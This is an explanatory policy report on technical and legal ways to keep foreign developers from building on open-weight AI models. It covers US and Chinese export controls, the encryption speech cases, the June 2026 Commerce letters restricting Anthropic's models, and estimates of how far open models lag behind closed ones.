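# Keeping foreign AI developers from building on openly released models: the technical and institutional options

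## How a foreign team builds on a released model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them, and they determine how it responds to an input. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model, and the developer has no practical way to take them back.

When a model is openly released, a university, a start-up and a laboratory in a rival country can all download the same files. Governments, companies and researchers have looked for ways to keep certain foreign developers from building on released models while leaving the models open to everyone else. They have written export rules and licence terms, and have proposed models that need a cryptographic permission to work, models that run only inside sealed chips, weights that resist retraining, and training projects in which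 no participant ever holds the whole model. The target developer is the foreign AI team that a measure is meant to exclude. In the American debate that team is usually a Chinese laboratory, but by 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so the question of exclusion also applied to American teams building on Chinese models.

### Open weights, open source and hosted services

A developer that wants to keep control of its model can offer it as a hosted service. The weights stay on its own servers, customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the developer can log what they ask, refuse them or cut them off. A government can also order the developer to cut off foreign users, but no order can recall weights that people have already downloaded. According to the National Law Review, the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic in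 June 2026 to suspend foreign access to its two newest models, and most of the world lost the more widely available one for nearly three weeks.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study of Chinese models, describes release as a gradient from fully closed models to freely downloadable ones. It calls a model open-weight if its weights are free to download, use and modify. Many people reserve the term "open source" for a model whose developer also shares the training data and code, which few developers do. A foreign team could use the data and code to repeat the training, given enough computers, but having the weights makes that unnecessary.

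### Six ways to use a release

The simplest way to build on a released model is to run it unchanged, which takes the weights and enough chips to hold them. This involves little contact with the developer. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran them on its own cloud servers without ever sending a query to Z.ai.

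Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a modest set of chosen examples, to teach it a task, a style or a subject. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter in use. A token is a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token, and the research institute Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would take about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about three millionths as much. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, put the price for a leading Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

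Continued pretraining changes the model more deeply. The team resumes training the released model to predict the next token, now on a large new body of text, such as Japanese or legal text. By the same arithmetic, training Qwen3-235B on 500 billion new tokens takes 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. That requires a large cluster of chips, but it is only 1.4 per cent of the compute used in the original training.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. Merging works best between models descended from the same base model, and it costs very little because it requires no training.

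In distillation, a team trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. Having the teacher's weights is a considerable advantage. The team can record the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next token, whereas a hosted service may return only the chosen text, and nobody can limit or monitor the team's queries. The team must still pay to run the teacher over a large amount of text and to train the student. A team can also distill a model through a hosted service, and American officials accused Chinese developers of doing this in bulk through fraudulent accounts.

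A team can also copy a released model's design without using its weights. Developers often describe a model's architecture and how they trained it, and a competitor can train its own model in a similar way. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, reported in *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024) that leading Chinese laboratories had used the architecture and training process of Llama, the American company Meta's open-weight model family, to build their own models with similar performance. Copying a design saves research, but the team still has to do all the computing needed to train the model.

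Running, fine-tuning or merging a released model requires its weights and comparatively little else. Continued pretraining and full-access distillation require a large computing cluster as well as the weights. Copying the design requires the largest cluster but no weights, so controls on weights cannot prevent it.

### Who has built on whom

At first, Chinese laboratories depended on American models. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, they hurried to produce their own models, and Meinhardt and colleagues report that many began by building on Llama and its architecture.

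Within three years, developers had shifted towards building on Chinese models. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. That month, 63 per cent of new derivatives on the site (models fine-tuned or otherwise adapted from an existing one) had a Chinese base. By mid-2026 Qwen alone was the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives, according to the National Law Review. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, from August 2026, counts more than 200,000 Qwen derivatives and gives Chinese models 41 per cent of the site's downloads over the preceding year. Meinhardt and colleagues had put the Chinese share of downloads at 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American developers. The Chinese share clearly rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the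 two counts may differ in method.

Some national AI projects build on foreign open models. In March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 as the country's largest model, with partial funding from Geniac, a government programme. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who inspected the model's configuration files found that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3, from a Hangzhou start-up. Another Geniac model, from the laboratory Abeja, is built on Qwen, as is Singapore's flagship SEA-LION. The National Law Review reports that K2 Think, a reasoning model from the United Arab Emirates, is also built on Qwen, and that South Korea dropped the internet company Naver from its national programme for relying on components that others had pretrained. American models still underlie more than a third of the sovereign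 projects that use an open base.

American companies also build on foreign models. The maker of the coding assistant Cursor fine-tuned its own coding model from a Chinese open-weight model, which made it much cheaper than what OpenAI and Anthropic offer, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The House Homeland Security Committee took documents and briefings from Cursor's maker, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash, and concluded that such use was already widespread and hard to track. Someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product without disclosing where it came from. Public counts therefore miss derivatives that companies don't disclose, and Rakuten's case came to light only because the files were available to read.

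### How far the open models trail

Whether a team wants a released model depends on what else it could get or make, so the gaps between open and closed models and between Chinese and American models both matter. The two comparisons are similar because the best open models of 2026 were Chinese, but they are not identical because some Chinese models were closed.

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single capability index and uses it to calculate how long ago the best closed models were as capable as the best open models are now. In 2026 the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 index points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

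CAISI compares models using a method from school examinations, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. It fits an ability θ to each model and a difficulty δ to each task, so that the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. CAISI's May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored it at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 (CAISI, 2026). On CAISI's scale, that gap means GPT-5.5 has about fourteen times the odds of solving a given task.

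Two further measurements cover cyber capability, the skill of finding and exploiting flaws in software. One comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the other from the running list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The most recent figure for Chinese models in general is a late November 2026 press estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

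| Published | Measurer | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | open against closed models, general index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro against the American frontier, five fields | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | open against closed models, general index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 against the American model it matched overall | about 6 months |
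| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 against the closed frontier, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 against the closed frontier, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Chinese models against the frontier | up to 9 months |

Much of the difference between the estimates comes from the choice of test. DeepSeek's own figures implied that V4 Pro trailed by about two months. CAISI estimated eight months, partly because it included tests that DeepSeek could not have seen. On a private test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On a public mathematics test, they scored 97 and 100. The Decoder remarked that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own, and noted that the gap had held fairly steady on Artificial Analysis's index, while CAISI found it widening.

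Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot released in July 2026, led to the same kind of disagreement. It beat the leading American models at building web interfaces on the public leaderboard Arena, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this as evidence against estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest frontier models in cyber work.

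By late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware links the Chinese models' slippage to tighter American rules on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation. It also notes that Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that disadvantaged the Chinese models, so nine months is best read as the top of the range.

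### Why the strongest teams are the hardest to exclude

A control on a released model makes the model harder to use. The teams with the most chips and the best engineers can overcome such obstacles most easily, and they also need the release least. The teams that a moderate obstacle would stop are mostly small laboratories, universities and national projects that have no substitute for a free base model, and these are seldom the teams a government wants to stop.

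At the end of 2025, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the highest-ranked American open model on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above it. If the US government had been able to keep gpt-oss-120b entirely out of Chinese hands, those five laboratories would have lost access to a model that ranked below ones they had already released.

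NTIA argued, however, that a release helps even a capable rival, which can learn from the design and spend on products what it would have spent on training. If an American company released the weights of a model as strong as the best closed ones, the best Chinese laboratories would gain several months, so a control that denied them that gain would have some value. Nobody has observed this case, because American companies have so far kept their strongest models behind hosted services.

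Research on technical locks tends to leave out attackers with large computing budgets. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026), which concerns weights that resist fine-tuning, defines its attacker as someone with a computing budget far smaller than either pretraining or distilling a comparable model would require. That definition fits a criminal group or a hobbyist, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba.

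### The excludability ratio

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, offer a way to put a number on this. They work at Pluralis Research, which develops methods for training one model on computers that belong to many different owners, and they needed to express how well such a model is protected from a participant who wants to leave with a copy. Their excludability ratio is

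E = C(M′) / C(M)

where C(M) is the computing needed to train the original model M from scratch, and C(M′) is the computing an outsider needs to obtain an equivalent model M′ by the best available attack. "Equivalent" means that the two models' scores on some agreed measure differ by no more than a small tolerance. If an attacker gets hold of the complete weights, E is zero. If the attacker's best course is to train again from the beginning, E is one.

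Take Qwen3-235B, which took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Suppose its owner had released it with a lock that an outsider could undo by training on 500 billion tokens. That training takes 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, so E is 0.014. Suppose instead that the outsider has only mismatched pieces of the model and needs 60 per cent of the original training compute to make them work together, the least that Long and colleagues found necessary in experiments on much smaller models. That takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so E is 0.6.

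Long and colleagues consider a ratio above 0.1 very likely out of reach for individual attackers and small coalitions, but a national champion could reach it. A tenth of Qwen3-235B's training compute is 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and Moonshot used about twelve times as much on a single model, Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even at a ratio of 0.6, the attack would have used half as much compute as Moonshot spent on that model. The ratio measures how much of the training compute the release saves the target developer, and whether the developer can supply the rest depends on its budget. An earlier paper on shared training, *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024), set the highest useful bar, which was that extraction should cost more than training from scratch. At that point a developer would train its own model, as the strongest ones already do.

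The ratio also measures only computing. A licence or an export rule, however strict, doesn't increase the FLOP needed to use a downloaded model, so E stays at zero. Such rules can exclude foreign developers only through penalties or the fear of them.

### Four tests for a measure

Four questions separate a measure that works from one that only looks strict.

1. Does it exclude the target developer? The relevant opponent is a laboratory with its own cluster, skilled engineers and perhaps the backing of its state. Success against a lone attacker with a few chips is weak evidence.
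2. Does it leave others free to use the model? Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model and will build on open ones. A measure that keeps them out as well has given up much of the reason for releasing the weights.
3. What does getting round it cost? The excludability ratio covers the computing. Money, delay, engineering effort and legal exposure come on top, and for some measures they are the whole of the cost.
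4. Do substitutes make it pointless? In its comments to NTIA the research organisation RAND advised anyone who wants to control open models to ask which foreign actors could re-create equally capable ones. By 2026 a team often had no need to re-create anything. A ratio of 0.6 on one model deters nobody when an equally good model is free to download from another country.

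## The American control on model weights, and its exemption for published ones

Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs them for products with both civilian and military uses. In January 2025, the bureau extended them to model weights for the first time in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. Developers could still publish weights without a licence.

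### What needed a licence

The control covered closed models whose training took 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. Training Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of that. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token would reach the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the threshold on training compute because capability tends to rise with it and developers set it in advance. It didn't set a lower threshold because weaker models were already stored all over the world and available from foreign suppliers, which would have made a control on them ineffective.

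A company needed a licence to send such weights to any country. The bureau would normally approve licences for 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of those countries could often skip the licence if they met security conditions. For all other countries, the bureau applied a presumption of denial, meaning an applicant should expect a refusal. It argued that a single leak could be permanent, since anyone can copy and send weights with ordinary computers.

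The control also applied to some weights produced abroad without American involvement. Under a foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some foreign goods made with American technology. The bureau treated a data centre as a plant and the weights as its product, so a model trained abroad on American-controlled chips fell under American law. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese company transferring its own model to another company inside China. If it had trained the model on controlled chips, it would have needed permission from the American government. American officials would probably have struggled to detect such a transfer, and even more to stop it.

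The control still allowed customers abroad to use even the most advanced models through an API, and foreign employees of American and allied companies to work with the weights. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department restricted both kinds of access for one company.

### Three exclusions, with examples

The control did not cover published weights, however much computation their training had used. An American company that had trained a model using 4 × 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence to send the weights to a company in India, and probably would not have got one. It could have posted the same file on a public website without a licence, and the Indian company and every laboratory in China could then have downloaded it.

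The bureau defended the exemption as a provisional judgement. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it assessed the best open models as less powerful than the best closed ones. It also said that open weights let small research groups study safety, and that small companies had built many of the leading translation tools on them.

Closed models weaker than the best published one were also exempt from the licence requirement, because a hostile government would have no reason to steal a model when it could download a better one. The bureau would estimate how many training operations were needed to match the best published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and any closed model trained with fewer was exempt. If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need no licence, even though it was at twice the basic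 threshold, while one trained with 3.5 × 10²⁶ would need one.

In January 2025 this exclusion exempted no models, since no published model was known to have passed 10²⁶ training operations. Each stronger release would have widened it, regardless of who published the model. A Chinese laboratory that published a powerful enough model would have lifted the American control on less powerful closed American models.

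The remaining exclusion covered closed models that a company had built on published weights with limited further training. A law-firm summary on Mondaq puts the limit at 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent, whichever is higher, but the bureau put it at 2 × 10²⁵ or 25 per cent in the rule's preamble. If a company adds 8 × 10²⁴ operations to a published model trained on 9.5 × 10²⁵, the total of 1.03 × 10²⁶ passes the threshold, but the addition is within both limits. If it adds 1.5 × 10²⁵ instead, it needs a licence under the lower limit but not under the higher one.

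The percentage mattered only for larger models. According to the preamble, the bureau would calculate it from the same estimate of the computation needed to match the best published model. With an estimate of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could add 10 per cent, or 3 × 10²⁵, and keep the result closed. Even the lower limit of 10²⁵ operations is about twice the computation used to train Qwen3-235B, so ordinary fine-tuning and most continued pretraining would have fallen within it.

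### What counts as published

The exemption comes from a general rule that has long left published technology and software outside the scope of American export regulations. The regulations treat something as published once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting how people pass it on, for instance in a library, at an open conference or on a public website.

Under that definition, the rule gave a developer no way to release a frontier model openly to most of the world while withholding it from a target developer. A developer that let everyone except Chinese companies download its weights would not have published them. If the model was above the threshold, the developer would have needed licences to send the weights to anyone else abroad. Mondaq makes the related point that an open-weight model's exclusion could depend on the terms of its licence.

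Published material is exempt for two reasons. First, a government gains little by licensing the export of something that foreigners can already read. Second, requiring a licence to publish lets officials decide what people may say, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech against that kind of control. Courts took up this constitutional question in the 1990s, when the government tried to control encryption software.

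### The encryption cases

Until 1996 the State Department classified strong encryption as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its code and a paper about it. The department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and the following year a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment.

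At the end of 1996 the government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but it still required a licence to post encryption code online. Anyone could export a printed book containing the same code. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, and applicants had no adequate way to get a prompt decision or challenge a refusal in court.

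The court then withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government exempted most published encryption source code from licensing. Three months later another appeals court, in Junger v. Daley, agreed that source code is protected speech and sent the case back to a lower court. Neither lawsuit ended in a final judgment striking down the controls. The government relaxed them first, partly because software companies were losing sales and strong encryption was already available abroad.

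### What a rule against publishing weights would have to overcome

The exemption for published material would be the easiest obstacle to remove, because the bureau wrote it and can amend it. The bureau has already made exceptions to it. Some published encryption software still falls under the export rules until its publisher notifies the government, and a January 2020 rule kept controls on files posted online that can be used to 3D-print a gun.

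Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, officials who want to control an "emerging" technology must normally invite public comment. They must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology and whether a control would limit its spread. Because Chinese laboratories publish the strongest open weights, a rule that stopped only American developers from publishing would be hard to justify on either consideration.

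A court would then have to decide whether publishing weights is speech. Source code counts as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. Weights are hundreds of billions of numbers that no one wrote and no one can read in the ordinary sense. That makes them more like the compiled form of a program, which runs on a machine but explains little to a person. Even the panel that ruled for Bernstein said that much software is probably not expressive. But researchers study weights directly to learn how models work, and publishing them is a normal way to share a scientific result.

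If the court treated a licence for weights as a licence to speak, the government would have to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint. The licensing scheme would need at least clear standards, quick decisions and review by a judge. A presumption of denial that officials could waive case by case looks much like the scheme the panel rejected in 1999.

The government would have a stronger case if it persuaded the court that it was regulating what weights do rather than what they communicate. In 2001 the federal appeals court in New York used that reasoning to uphold a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, although it accepted that the code was speech. The government would still have to show that the rule served an important interest, burdened no more speech than necessary, and would be at least partly effective. Effectiveness would be difficult to show if the target developer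 could download an equally capable model elsewhere.

### Non-enforcement and rescission

The Commerce Department never enforced the control on closed weights. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to rescind it. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, and as the National Law Review pointed out, the department could have started enforcing it without notice or a new rule.

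The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked whether the announcement was one. GAO, Congress's audit office, answered a year after the announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce was a rule, but that the planned rescission could not yet be reviewed because the department had not taken the steps needed to carry it out.

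The Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on 15 November 2026, mainly about foreign companies' remote use of American chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but takes effect only when the Federal Register publishes it. The Federal Register had not published it by 18 November.

### The June 2026 letters

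While the weights control went unused, the Commerce Department found a faster way to restrict a model: a letter to the developer. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Three days later, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign person, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that the company could not block only foreign users at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

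Officials believed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, a concern Amazon had raised, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In his letter, Lutnick described the danger as use by military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which cited a copy Reuters had seen. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique it had been shown found only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too.

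The document was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a particular company needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this one unprecedented in its breadth, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

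Its legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied on the 2018 act's power over emerging technologies, which the department had never used, and on a regulation about military intelligence users. But a customer who sends questions to a hosted model never receives the weights, and the bureau had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown reports that an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to.

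The restrictions lasted 18 days. On 26 June a second letter restored access to Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future releases. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls. In July, Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review.

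The government cut off every foreign user within hours. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June instead, people would have had three days to copy them, and the letter would not have affected those copies. The export regulations also would not have covered published weights. But the cut-off took the models away from American customers as well. A company that had checked its users' nationality in advance could have cut off only the foreign ones, but it would have had to ask every customer for identification.

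### The dispute over open releases

Six days after the first letter, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with the same capability remained unrestricted. Their letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), points to a serious inconsistency. The department had pulled a hosted model because its safeguards might fail, but removing the safeguards from a downloaded model takes few resources, and the developer cannot see the misuse or repair the fault.

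The case for controlling open releases is that a mistaken release is permanent and benefits rival laboratories along with everyone else. This case gets stronger as the models improve. The federal review process that followed in 2026 left the gap for open models in place. The trade publication Forkast noted that the process would cover a closed model that kept attacking computer systems, but not an open-weight model with the same ability. The framework expressly avoided restricting open models after release, though the administration signalled that this could change.

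NTIA had considered the case for restrictions in 2024 and found too little evidence either to impose them or to rule them out for good. It wanted the government to measure the risk that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and textbooks, and to keep the option of acting later. It also saw that the government could get some warning, and prepare, by testing the strongest closed models, because their capabilities are a good guide to what open models will be able to do later. In 2026, open models trailed closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, which left some time to repair vulnerable software. The US government would still have no power to stop the release of an open model with the same capabilities, which would probably come from a Chinese laboratory.

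The main objection to a control is that developers who could no longer download a good American model would build on Chinese ones such as Qwen or DeepSeek, as many already do. By mid-2026, according to the National Law Review, Chinese models handled roughly 61 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The June letters made such a shift more likely by showing foreign customers that they could be cut off from hosted American models, which made downloadable ones more appealing. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that an American power to switch off access would also hurt American AI companies, and European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

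Supporters of a control on publication can answer that it need not cover most releases. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, and a rule on publication could use the same threshold. American developers could publish anything up to the level of the best Chinese open model and would need a licence only above it. This threshold would have blocked none of the leading American open models of 2025, which ranked below Chinese ones.

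Under such a limit, American open models could match the Chinese ones but never surpass them, so developers using Chinese base models would have little reason to switch back to American ones. The limit would protect the American lead only if a company wanted to publish a frontier model, and companies were already keeping most of the models it would cover closed for commercial reasons.

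## China's draft export licences for its own open models

In 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese, so China's government was better placed than any other to withhold such models. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, and the rest solar power and biomedicine.

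Beijing has revised the catalogue regularly since 2001. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

### Prohibited and licensed technologies

Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), counts six of the AI technologies as prohibited and 17 as restricted.

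Much of the technology in the prohibited group could directly harm the Chinese state. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that writes malicious code and alters it to escape detection, agents for defence or core government systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive class of data. The restricted group includes the core technology of frontier models, some chip designs, tools that find software flaws, and software for running clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

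Models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would also need a licence. A developer could avoid this requirement if the data was lawfully public, or if it made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data and the developer met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. The Straits Times described important data and model size as parts of a single test, but both law firms treat them as separate tests, so a very large model would need a licence even if its developer had used no important data.

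### What counts as an export

The commerce ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. The ministry explained how this applies to AI models in answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The routes abroad for a restricted model would work as follows.

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website, app or other hosted service | Not an export |
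| Lightweight version on the user's own device | Not an export |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Open release of the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Weights delivered to a foreign customer to run | Export that needs a licence |

Hosted access, which the American letters of June 2026 cut off, would thus remain free of Chinese export controls. The ministry promises that exports of open releases can proceed upon registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what this would mean in practice and warned that the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect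 open-weight ecosystem*). Z.ai, for example, already offers its models through Amazon's cloud.

The ministry also promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai in July. It could therefore favour members when a company delivers weights directly, but not when a company releases them openly, because American laboratories could download them too.

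The announcement's registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if it began the export before 16 October. The requirement covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, and passing control of it to a foreign owner. Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, would have fallen into the last category. The ministry can extend the requirement to other cases.

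Companies must judge for themselves whether the duty applies to them. It is unclear whether an open release counts, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology, says this may refer to open-sourcing.

### Three thresholds for frontier models

A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or has reached a "global leading" level of capability. Core technology means the weights, source code, architecture, important checkpoints (copies saved during training) and methods of making the model train or run faster.

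The compute threshold is the same as the American one, and as of 20 October no released Chinese model was known to have reached it. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Chinese laboratories are short of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power.

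Their designs also reduce the number of operations needed for training. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses 71 billion for each token, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. At six operations per parameter per token, Alibaba would have to train it on about 235 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, compared with the about 36 trillion it used to train Qwen3-235B.

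The size threshold applies to total parameters, so it covers these models. ChinaTalk found four Chinese entries above two trillion parameters in Epoch AI's data: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.8 series. Qwen4-Max, launched a few weeks later, also exceeds the threshold. The largest models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai were below it but near or above one trillion parameters, and their next ones could exceed it. In September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion parameters.

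A developer could get below two trillion parameters fairly easily. Alibaba could remove a sixth of Qwen4-Max's parameters by using fewer sub-networks, and still apply 71 billion parameters to each token. The model would probably lose some capability, but perhaps not much. A company could also keep its largest model closed and publish a smaller one trained on the larger model's outputs.

The capability threshold is much vaguer. A model meets it by ranking in the global top ten in public evaluations by major testing organisations or industry platforms. The draft names no official ranking, and a model can qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or something else. Kimi K3 would qualify because it led a leaderboard for building web interfaces. A DeepSeek model with fewer than two trillion parameters could qualify through heavy use alone. Alibaba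 reported that Qwen4-Max narrowly beat GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 in coding, but nobody had independently verified those scores.

Developers can't reliably design a model to miss every top ten, because its rank depends on its competitors and on which tests officials choose, but they can choose when to release it. Akin reports that a model's ranking at the time of export is the one that counts, and a model no outsider has tested has no public ranking. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded its weights on 27 July, after the model had topped the leaderboard. A smaller model whose weights went online on its first day might escape the threshold, unless officials relied on the developer's own test results.

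### The exemption for public models

The draft exempts AI technology already made public through open release or academic publication. A licence could no longer keep such technology in the country. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed two trillion parameters, but their developers have published the weights, so foreign teams could keep using them. The exemption would not cover training code or checkpoints that the developers had kept private.

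The American control on weights let a developer avoid licensing by publishing a model. Under the Chinese draft, publishing a restricted model counts as an export, and the exemption applies only after publication. The Chinese government could therefore intervene before the weights are uploaded, after which it can no longer keep them from foreign teams.

A model above the thresholds would be permanently exempt if released before the revised catalogue takes effect, but would need a licence if released afterwards. ChinaTalk expects this to encourage companies to rush out such models. The strength of the incentive depends on whether they trust the promise of automatic licences. Alibaba, however, did not rush to publish its new flagship model.

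### What developers changed before any final rule

Officials had begun discussing limits with the laboratories months earlier. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both open and closed. Reuters' sources said any limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as offences under the National Security Law.

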